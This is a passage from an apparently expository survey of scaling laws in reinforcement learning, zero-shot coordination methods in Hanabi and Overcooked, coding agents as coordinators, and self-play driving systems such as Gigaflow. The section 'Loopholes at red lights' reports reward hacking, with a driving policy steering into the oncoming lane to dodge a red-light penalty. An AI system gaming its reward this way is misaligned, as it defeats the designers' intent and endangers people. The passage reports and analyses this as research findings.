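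The Elo forecasts are impressive for such a large jump, but they overestimate the gains at the largest budget. According to the fitted laws, going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations should have added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. Agents of the recommended size gained about 210 and 123. The Craftax curve may have begun to flatten, which a straight line cannot represent, but we can't be sure from only one budget at that scale.

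The researchers also used small runs to predict the best batch size, learning rate and network size for the large runs. At 10¹⁸ operations, the predicted network was 31 per cent too large in StarPilot and 3 per cent too large in Craftax, which lowered the ratings by only 8 and 25 points respectively. The largest Craftax run scored 54.0 per cent, compared with a previous record of 20.6 per cent, although it used 135 billion observations instead of 4 billion.

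Larger compute budgets usually favour larger networks, but one result in Craftax went against this trend. The larger of two networks was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents first learned to fight enemies, which is fairly easy, then discovered the entrance to a dungeon, where they could earn more, and largely stopped fighting. Replacing a skill needs no extra capacity, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. Records of the agents' achievements fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the game.

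Zheng and colleagues connect the reversal with ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They argue that not every environment will have a scaling law, because this interference depends on how a particular environment and learning algorithm interact. The argument could apply more strongly to self-play, where opponents regularly make old skills useless, but the study provides no direct evidence of that because its agents had no opponents.

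### Reinforcement learning for language models

Researchers now fit similar curves when they train language models by reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and co-workers relate the share of correct answers to compute with an S-shaped curve, the same one that Bailey and colleagues later fitted to their theorem prover. If the share starts at 0 and can reach 1, the curve becomes

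R = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is the expected-score formula again, with the test questions as a fixed opponent whose compute is C_mid. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the experiments behind this work used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and describes the curve as a way to extrapolate from early, low-compute runs to large ones. However, the held-out questions came from the same distribution as the training questions.

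*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on other kinds of question too. It fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Forecasts for mathematics, the main subject of training, were reliable, while those for coding and planning were more erratic. An S-shaped curve and a straight line fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the early data did not show which one later training would follow. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Similarly, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the runs its compute budget allowed were too short to locate the ceiling, so its forecasts cover only the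 part of the curve before it flattens.

A model's accuracy can also rise smoothly while its methods change. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. The average number of solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, the model went from three strategies to one. Neither fitted curve shows which strategies would survive.

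### What a rating leaves out

None of these scaling studies forecasts how a team will coordinate. The closest result is Neumann and Gros's observation that, in a 2021 study of simulated humanoid football by Liu and co-workers, teams' Elo ratings appear to rise with the logarithm of the training data, with an exponent of about 0.5. A team trained on twice as much data as its opponent would then have an expected score of about 59 per cent. This forecast would be the same whether the team improved by passing more, spreading out or kicking more accurately.

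Ratings are calculated only from who beat whom, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart. They are also relative, so if all the teams in a league learned to pass equally well and their chances against one another stayed the same, their ratings would not change. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own measure, which has no direct connection to what an agent does in the task.

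Average return is tied to the task, but it too can hide differences in coordination. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) studied teams whose agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. They trained teams with several learning algorithms in nine versions of this environment and compared the algorithms in pairs. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two average returns differed by no more than 1 per cent. In 31 of those 121, one team had at least twice as many conflicts over tasks as the other, and in 38, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other.

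A twofold difference can be small in absolute terms if conflicts are rare, and these teams differed in their algorithms, not their compute. The comparisons therefore do not prove that coordination is unpredictable for a single algorithm, but they do mean that someone could forecast the return exactly and still not know how often teammates get in one another's way.

Changing the reward confirmed that a team's conflict rate can fall with almost no change in its return. Cardei and colleagues retrained three kinds of team with a penalty for agents that lost a conflict. Conflict rates fell by 22.4, 11.7 and 3.8 per cent, while the return from the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4 per cent in every case.

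Adding agents had less regular effects than adding compute has in the board games. A larger team could earn more or less depending on the algorithm, while conflicts generally increased with team size. For language models, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls it an open question when several agents do better than one strong model with tools. Qian and co-workers proposed an S-shaped law for the benefit of adding agents, but it has not been shown to hold universally.

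Jha and colleagues measured coordination directly during training and in teams of different sizes. In the maze task, for example, messages nearly halved the overlap between the rooms teammates explored. But the researchers did not fit a curve relating these measures to compute. Their upper limit on success in the number-sorting task is closer to a forecast of coordination, but it is not based on compute.

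To forecast coordination from compute, researchers would first have to choose a measure, such as conflicts per decision or the distance between teammates. A single measure can be misleading. In a simulated warehouse, Cardei and colleagues found that one team's robots almost never blocked one another but delivered only 0.12 items per episode. Another team's robots blocked one another about 14 times as often and delivered 2.7 items. A falling rate of interference might therefore mean that the robots are working together better or that they are doing very little.

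The measure would also have to follow a regular curve, and in self-play it may not. In hide-and-seek, a line fitted to the rise in ramp use would have kept rising when actual use fell, after the hiders began to lock the ramps away. A smooth curve fitted to the successful runs would not show the batch size below which training failed.

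## Why separately trained teams adopt incompatible conventions

Many games have several equally good strategies, and game theorists use the term equilibrium selection for the question of which one the players will settle on. Teammates from the same training run learn the same convention together, so the choice causes trouble only when an agent has to work with people or with agents from another run. Researchers call success with such a partner, without any practice together, zero-shot coordination.

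### How chance selects a convention

In the narrow-road game, two drivers score 1 point if they keep to the same side. Suppose one policy controls both drivers and keeps left with probability p. Their expected score is

p² + (1 − p)²

which is lowest when p is 0.5. If the random starting weights happen to put p at 0.51, keeping left pays slightly more than keeping right. Training therefore raises p, which makes keeping left pay even more, until p reaches 1. From 0.49, the same process ends with both drivers keeping right. A run of luck in the first few games can also tip the balance.

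Larger games contain many arbitrary choices, such as which of two cars yields at a junction. If two training runs each settle ten independent two-way choices at random, with both options equally likely, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, agents learned to pick the same one of the nine and scored 1. But two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average. They would have scored 0.9 if both had picked the tenth lever, which stands out from the rest.

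Training hardly helps agents coordinate with strangers. Agents that choose among all ten levers at random average 0.099, whether they play a copy of themselves or a stranger. Training raises the self-play score to 1, but the expected cross-play score only to 0.111.

### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, makes arbitrary choices stop paying during training. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling situations, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Shuffling the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but exchanging one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. In every training game, the algorithm applies a randomly chosen symmetry to the partner, so a partner whose policy picks lever 3 may in fact pull lever 7. The objective is

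π* = arg max E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, J is their expected score, and E averages over all symmetries φ with equal weight. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²) instead.

When Other-Play relabels the partner's levers, an agent that always picks the same 1-point lever matches its partner one time in nine and averages 0.11 points, even in training. The 0.9-point lever stays the same under every relabelling, so it becomes the best choice. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that labels carry no meaning that both designers could exploit.

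Other-Play can't help when every good option has a mirror image. On the narrow road, swapping the partner's left and right half the time makes the partner equally likely to be on either side, so every policy averages 0.5. If both drivers could also stop and earn 0.8 each, Other-Play would train them to stop.

### Hanabi

Researchers often test these methods on the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25, and the game ends if the players make three mistakes. A player can use a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

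Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, an established self-play method for the game. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. For each method they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
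|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

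Some arbitrary conventions still work after relabelling. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't change it, but an unfamiliar partner could not guess it.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a published self-play bot. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games. The sample is small, and the self-play bot came from an earlier project, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference.

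Other-Play's main drawback is that the designer has to supply the symmetries. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi but much harder in an irregular environment. Even with a complete list, separately trained teams may still adopt incompatible policies, because several such policies can be equally good under Other-Play's objective.

### Rewarding randomness

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a method that needs no list of symmetries. To encourage exploration, PPO usually includes a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. With a large enough α, the bonus outweighs the advantage of committing to an arbitrary convention. Forkel and colleagues proved that above some finite α, an idealized form of training leads to the same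 policy from every starting point. Random choices lower the score, so after training each agent always takes its most probable action.

In four-player Hanabi, PPO agents trained with α at 0.01 scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. Agents trained with α at 0.05 scored 24.34 in self-play and 24.10 in cross-play. An engineer who compared only self-play scores would have chosen the agents trained at 0.01, which fail almost completely with separately trained partners.

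A guessing game shows where the method stops working. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must say which it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also end the game and receive 1 point. In self-play, Alice and Bob learn to use the light as a code for the animal, which earns 10 points, but a partner from another run may have learned the opposite code, which gives −10. With a high α, Alice learns to show Bob the animal, which reliably earns 7 points.

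If showing the animal deducts 8 points, it is still worth 2, which is more than ending the game. But agents trained with a high α ended the game, because Bob acted partly at random and Alice could not count on him to guess correctly after she took the deduction. In Yokai, a cooperative card game that also tests memory, separate runs became compatible only when α was too high for the agents to learn effectively.

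### Varying the partners or the kitchen

Another approach is to expose an agent to many conventions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) did this in Overcooked, a simulation in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. Its method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. It then trains a new agent with all these copies as partners. The copies no longer learn, so the new agent must adapt to them.

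Fictitious co-play needs partially trained partners in the training population. Paired with a model of human play, its agents delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when they had trained only with fully trained partners. In a study with 114 people, the agents trained with both kinds of partner delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a model that imitated human players, and participants preferred them. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population to cover its strategies.

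Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead, training agents only with themselves but in billions of different layouts. An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button. That habit is useless in a new kitchen, so an agent that keeps changing kitchens has to learn what making soup requires.

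Every method trained for 3 billion steps. The cross-environment agents had never seen the five standard kitchens, but in cross-play there they did better than agents trained in those kitchens, including those that used fictitious co-play. On 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored zero. In tests with 80 people, the cross-environment agents outscored fictitious co-play but not E3T. E3T makes the training partner partly random, and its agents had trained in the kitchens used for the test. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents as better partners and collided with them least often.

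Conventions may have played only a small part in these results. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most failures between separately trained agents in the original Overcooked happen because the agents face situations they never encountered in training. This can happen even when two agents follow similar strategies, because they may differ in timing or in where they put a plate.

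Gessler and colleagues tested this by starting training games from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so different agents had no chance to agree on conventions. In one kitchen, cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 and self-play scores from 163 to 184. Training in many kitchens probably helps partly because it also exposes agents to many more situations.

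Gessler and colleagues then designed Overcooked V2, in which wide experience is not enough. Cooks see only their surroundings, and often only one of them knows which recipe to make. They gain 20 points for a correct dish and lose 20 for a wrong one. In some kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe but loses 5 points. In others, the cooks can learn the recipe from whether a delivery succeeded, or the informed cook must show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot. The table lists self-play scores, then cross-play scores, for the simpler kitchen of each type.

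| Training method | Recipe button | Delivery feedback | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starting situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by inventing signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the counter. Separately trained partners misread these signals and repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. Fictitious co-play had the smallest gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, but largely because its agents performed poorly even with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population, and a larger one might have done better.

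### Coding agents

Although these results suggested that further progress would need new learning algorithms, in November 2026 Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much better scores from general-purpose language models that write programs, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Each model had two hours to write a policy as ordinary code, test it in games against itself and revise it. The researchers told each model to write a policy that would work with independently written partners, but gave it no such partners to test with and no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

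The researchers ran each model six times, with a fresh workspace and a differently worded prompt each time, and paired the resulting programs. In the three kitchens in the table, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 137, 155 and 191 in cross-play, while the best scores in the table are 46, 6 and 112. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134, 172 and 196. In one version of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play.

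Some programs adapted to their partner during the game. In one, a cook held up the ingredient the recipe called for, and if its partner stayed inactive for too long, the cook went to press the recipe button instead.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that an older generation of language models struggled even in minimal coordination games, largely because they misunderstood the problem and reasoned poorly about their partner's beliefs. Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement since then to stronger models and repeated testing. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt, without running any code, already beat the best earlier method in nine of ten environments. In all 30 combinations of model and environment, revising the programs after test games improved on the first version submitted for testing.

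Shared training data may be another reason. Six runs of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, while six neural networks trained from scratch share only their design and training method. The models might instead have read about the benchmark. When questioned, Claude Fable 5.1 named all six Overcooked V2 kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra named none and could not describe their coordination problems. Its programs still scored 66 and 77 in cross-play in two newly designed kitchens, where PPO agents scored 31 and 36.

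This makes memorized solutions an unlikely explanation, but models can share more than facts about a benchmark. Two people who lose each other in New York may both head for the same obvious landmark, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Models trained on similar text may likewise converge on the same solution, and copies of one model can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together better than the earlier methods did, but those models learned from much of the same human writing. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of shared knowledge and reasoning.

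The coding agents were weaker in Hanabi, where Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.50 in cross-play, compared with 24.43 for high-entropy PPO. The researchers suspect that code is a poor way to keep track of what a long series of hints implies. But the models could follow written conventions. When paired with a bot that plays by a set of human conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 without instructions and 20.25 after the model read a description of those conventions.

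Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play with an added incentive to choose the same actions as a program that follows the written conventions. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the guiding programs, the networks scored 24.14 in cross-play and 21.97 with the convention-following bot. The designer of such a system can therefore choose the convention instead of having to predict which one will emerge.

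### What cross-play between seeds measures

Cross-play between seeds measures whether one training method leads to compatible policies from different random starting points. A low score may reflect clashing conventions, but unfamiliar situations can cause the same failures. Even agents that score highly may fail with other partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues point out that every seed might learn the same arbitrary habit, such as always moving clockwise round the kitchen, so they also paired their agents with agents trained by other methods.

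Hanabi agents that score well with separately trained copies of themselves can still score poorly with human-like partners. Chirra and colleagues paired several kinds of agent with bots trained on records of human games, which are skilled enough to average 23.80 with each other. High-entropy PPO agents scored 24.43 with agents trained from other random seeds but only 11.64 with the bots. That was no better than ordinary PPO agents, which scored 15.63 with other seeds and 13.60 with the bots. Strong entropy regularization had made all the seeds learn the same convention, which people don't use.

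More compute alone is unlikely to close the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, because self-play doesn't reward agents for choosing conventions that strangers would also choose. Extra network capacity may even widen the gap. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly across seeds when they had the simplest networks, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complex and different strategies appeared.

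Chirra and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. When they asked models to maximize self-play scores in Overcooked V2, the more capable models scored higher but had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. When they asked for programs that would work with independently written partners, the more capable models scored higher in cross-play. Both cases used the same time limit and tools, and differed only in the goal and the rule for choosing the final program.

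## Self-play driving: which traffic rules agents learn and which they miss

People share conventions for driving, and a car trained by self-play has to adopt them, because conventions that work only among its own copies could be dangerous. Researchers have run self-play driving at very large scale and report both excellent benchmark scores and basic failures to follow traffic rules.

### How Gigaflow works

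*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator and training system built at Apple. One policy controls every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian. The policy and the network that predicts its rewards together have only about six million parameters. The agents drive on eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors. Each simulated world has up to 150 agents.

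A full training run covers a trillion state transitions, each moving one agent forward by 0.3 seconds. This adds up to 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years, of driving. The run uses no human driving data, takes less than ten days on eight GPUs, and costs under $8,000 at public cloud prices.

Agents earn reward for reaching their destinations and lose it for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, driving against the direction of their lane and crossing a stop line at a red light. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly sets most of the weights on these terms for each agent, so some agents drive cautiously while others run red lights. The policy has to cope with all of them, and it receives only the weights of the agent it controls. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

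Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also wanted a driver that could stay safe without others' cooperation, so they had up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

Gigaflow's rewards could have taught agents to run long red lights. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a destination worth 1 point loses about 0.03 points of its value during a 10-second wait and 0.18 during a one-minute wait. An agent penalized 0.1 points for running a red light would wait at the short light but drive through the long one. The engineers therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, and the policy still waited at much longer ones in tests.

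### What emerged, and when

The agents learned zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns entering one. They also got through crowded roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights, and sometimes untangled gridlocks. They received no explicit reward for taking turns, so this coordination was emergent. But the engineers built in the rule about which side of the road to use, by giving each lane a direction on the map and penalizing agents for driving against it.

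To follow the agents' progress, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a highway and watched the cars merge:

| State transitions | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 10⁸ | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 10⁹ | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 × 10⁹ | Cars begin to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10¹⁰ | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes succeed |
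| 10¹¹ | All cars reliably get through |

In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. The agents mastered the right turn first, and managed the left turns and U-turns reliably only after 10¹² transitions. The last tenfold increase in training therefore helped a great deal with the left turns and U-turns but hardly at all with the right turn. In both tests, the agents learned the easier movements first. A forecaster might have guessed that order, but it is much harder to guess how much training each movement would need.

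### Benchmarks and the 17.5-year figure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses hand-designed hazards on simulated routes, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded traffic. Each score is out of 100, and the CARLA scores are averages over three sets of routes.

| Benchmark | Best earlier specialist | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
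| CARLA | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged only five of them both avoidable and the policy's fault. The results are strong evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps and traffic. However, most of the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the results are weaker evidence that the policy can drive among people.

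In Gigaflow's best-known result, vehicles averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. But every vehicle in the Gigaflow test was a copy of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement and restored regular traffic lights. The figure therefore doesn't measure how safely the policy drives among drivers unlike itself.

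### The Tartu reproduction

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to use a self-play policy to drive a real car in the city. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen reported their attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026). They trained two networks with similar rewards and random weights. The one they studied most closely was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

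The Transformer scored only 29, 17 and 23 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored 93, 99 and 92. The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, but it lost many points by breaking rules at traffic lights and stop signs.

Sisask and colleagues then built 63 scenarios at junctions and roundabouts in Tartu in which two cars would collide if neither changed speed. One car was on the main road, and the other approached from a side road with a stop line, where it had to give way. The same policy drove both cars. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority.

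The reward explains why both outcomes can survive training:

| | Side-road car waits | Side-road car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car waits | Both lose time | Both get through |
| Main-road car goes | Both get through | Crash |

Both cars get through as long as exactly one waits, and the reward is the same whichever one it is. As on the narrow road, self-play only has to lead the agents to compatible choices, but traffic law specifies which car must wait.

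The 59 per cent is 37 of 63 cases. If a coin toss decided each case, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time, so there is little sign of a general preference for either road. But when the researchers hid the stop lines and repeated the test, the same car gave way in 62 of the 63 cases. In the other case, the side-road car correctly waited once the line was hidden. Some feature of each scene other than the stop line, such as the cars' positions or speeds, must have decided who went first.

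Copies of a policy can thus coordinate safely while following the wrong rule of the road. A safety test that counted only collisions among these copies would have given the policy a perfect score. The experiment did not include human drivers, so it doesn't show how often the policy would brake in time for someone who insisted on priority.

The policy learned some rules without a specific reward for them. In 127 of 128 tests it moved into the correct lane before turning, though only one to three seconds ahead for left turns. It was less consistent at crosswalks. It stopped for waiting pedestrians in 39 per cent of cases. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind in 71 per cent and cut in front in 15 per cent.

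### Loopholes at red lights

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lanes that enter a junction, and a vehicle loses points if it touches the line while the line is red. The line does not cover the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, and in about 16 per cent of them the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven round the line. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward or avoiding a penalty in a way the designer did not intend.

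The other 84 per cent were much less alarming, because the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. The training reward defined violations differently, so the raw number of violations makes the policy's driving look worse than it was.

The same is true of stop signs. Sisask and colleagues observed 117 violations, and in 62 per cent of them there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24 per cent the driver gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent the driver did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

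### Why the results differed

Missing rewards best explain the behaviour at junctions. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers did not penalize cars for driving over the lines. They would have preferred to reward cars for giving way, but have not found a general method for detecting it.

It is less clear that rewards explain the difference from Gigaflow. In their main text, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a penalty for running stop signs, but their reward formula has a term for red lights and none for stop signs. If the formula is complete, Gigaflow had no direct incentive to stop at stop signs, yet it almost never ran one in CARLA. It also rarely ran red lights, and Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic-light reward was much like their own. However, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not report a test of who gives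 way at junctions, so Gigaflow may have the same fault.

The Tartu networks had around 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. Network size is probably not the main cause, because larger networks made little difference in the group's preliminary experiments. The gap in experience was much greater. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, equivalent to about 6 × 10⁹ of Gigaflow's transitions. After that much training, Gigaflow's agents could not yet merge reliably from the far lane. Longer training would probably make the Tartu policy more skilful, but there is no obvious reason it would teach the policy to give way on the correct road while the reward is the same whichever road gives way.

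Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and the Tartu policies had not, which explains part of the gap in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar tight turns caused some cars to stop halfway round. But the errors in the junction tests occurred on the Tartu map, where the policy had trained, so an unfamiliar map cannot explain them.

The Tartu policy also relied too much on other drivers' cooperation. In some CARLA scenes, it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked and stayed there because neither made way. Training data from the Transformer's own run suggest that safety depended heavily on the other driver. Each agent had a collision penalty with a random weight between 0 and 1. Pairs that included a driver with a weight below 0.1 should make up about 19 per cent of all pairs, but such drivers were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. The other driver's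 weight made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to avoid a careless one. Gigaflow included erratic drivers to address this problem, but Sisask and colleagues describe no equivalent in their training.

The Tartu group changed the map, network, rewards and amount of training together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

### Adding a little human data

Another way to choose between conventions is to use examples of human driving. In June 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how many examples this takes. They first trained a network, the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers from a dataset collected by the robotaxi company Waymo. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play, minimizing

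L = L_PPO + λ × E[ D(τ, π) ]

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, τ the anchor's probabilities for each action, π the policy's, and E an average over the situations the policy meets. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) ln( τ(a) / π(a) )

The sum runs over all actions a, and the weight λ was 0.075. Suppose the anchor brakes at a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps going. A policy that brakes with probability 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37 and receives a penalty of 0.03. If it brakes with probability 0.1, the penalty is 0.13. Both penalties are small compared with the 1 point an agent loses for a collision. But when two conventions are equally safe, even a small penalty can lead agents to adopt the human one.

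The rest of the reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training covered about 63 years of driving and took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the best policy from each setting in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table also gives collision rates when copies of the policy drove together. A collision counts as at fault if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

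| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | Left the road | Trips completed without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The last three columns show the tests with recorded traffic. Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data did not clearly reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour was 23.3 per cent without an anchor and 2.0 per cent with one.

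The anchor, a network trained on 30 minutes of data, completed only 37 per cent of its trips without incident when it drove alone among recorded traffic. The policy therefore gained most of its skill from self-play, and the anchor influenced how it used that skill.

Variety in the training scenes mattered even more. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on between 10 and 50,000 scenes, each with its own map, and tested them in 200 especially difficult ones. At-fault collision rates with recorded traffic were:

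| Training maps | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

An anchor cannot make up for a narrow range of maps. The system also took more from real traffic than the "30 minutes", because the road layouts, starting positions and destinations in all these scenes came from Waymo's recordings. This information is easier to collect than good demonstrations, but collecting it still takes work.

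The recorded road users could not react to the policy, so these tests do not fully measure coordination with people. The policy also received no information about traffic lights or signs, so it cannot have learned to obey them, although Cornelisse and colleagues observed that it gave way at junctions more often than the policy without an anchor.

### What anchoring costs

With 30 minutes of data, the policy caused fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often, so the share of trips without incident hardly changed. Ten minutes of data lowered that share. Trips also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Part of this slowdown is a benefit, because the policy without an anchor drove much faster than people do.

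*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, needed far more human data. It anchored self-play to a large pretrained model that predicts how people will move in traffic. Agents were rewarded for actions that were likely under the model and penalised when their action probabilities differed from the model's. On Waymo's realism benchmark, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings, the score rose from 0.710 without the anchor to 0.741 with it. The collision rate barely changed, falling from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent, so more human-like driving is not necessarily much safer.

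This method requires a reference model trained on human driving, and each run took 24 to 48 hours. The reference model does not have to be very good. When Chang and colleagues used a small one with a realism score of 0.636, the resulting policy still scored 0.732. The benchmark can also penalize safe driving that differs from the recording. One agent scored low for driving straight on because the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot.

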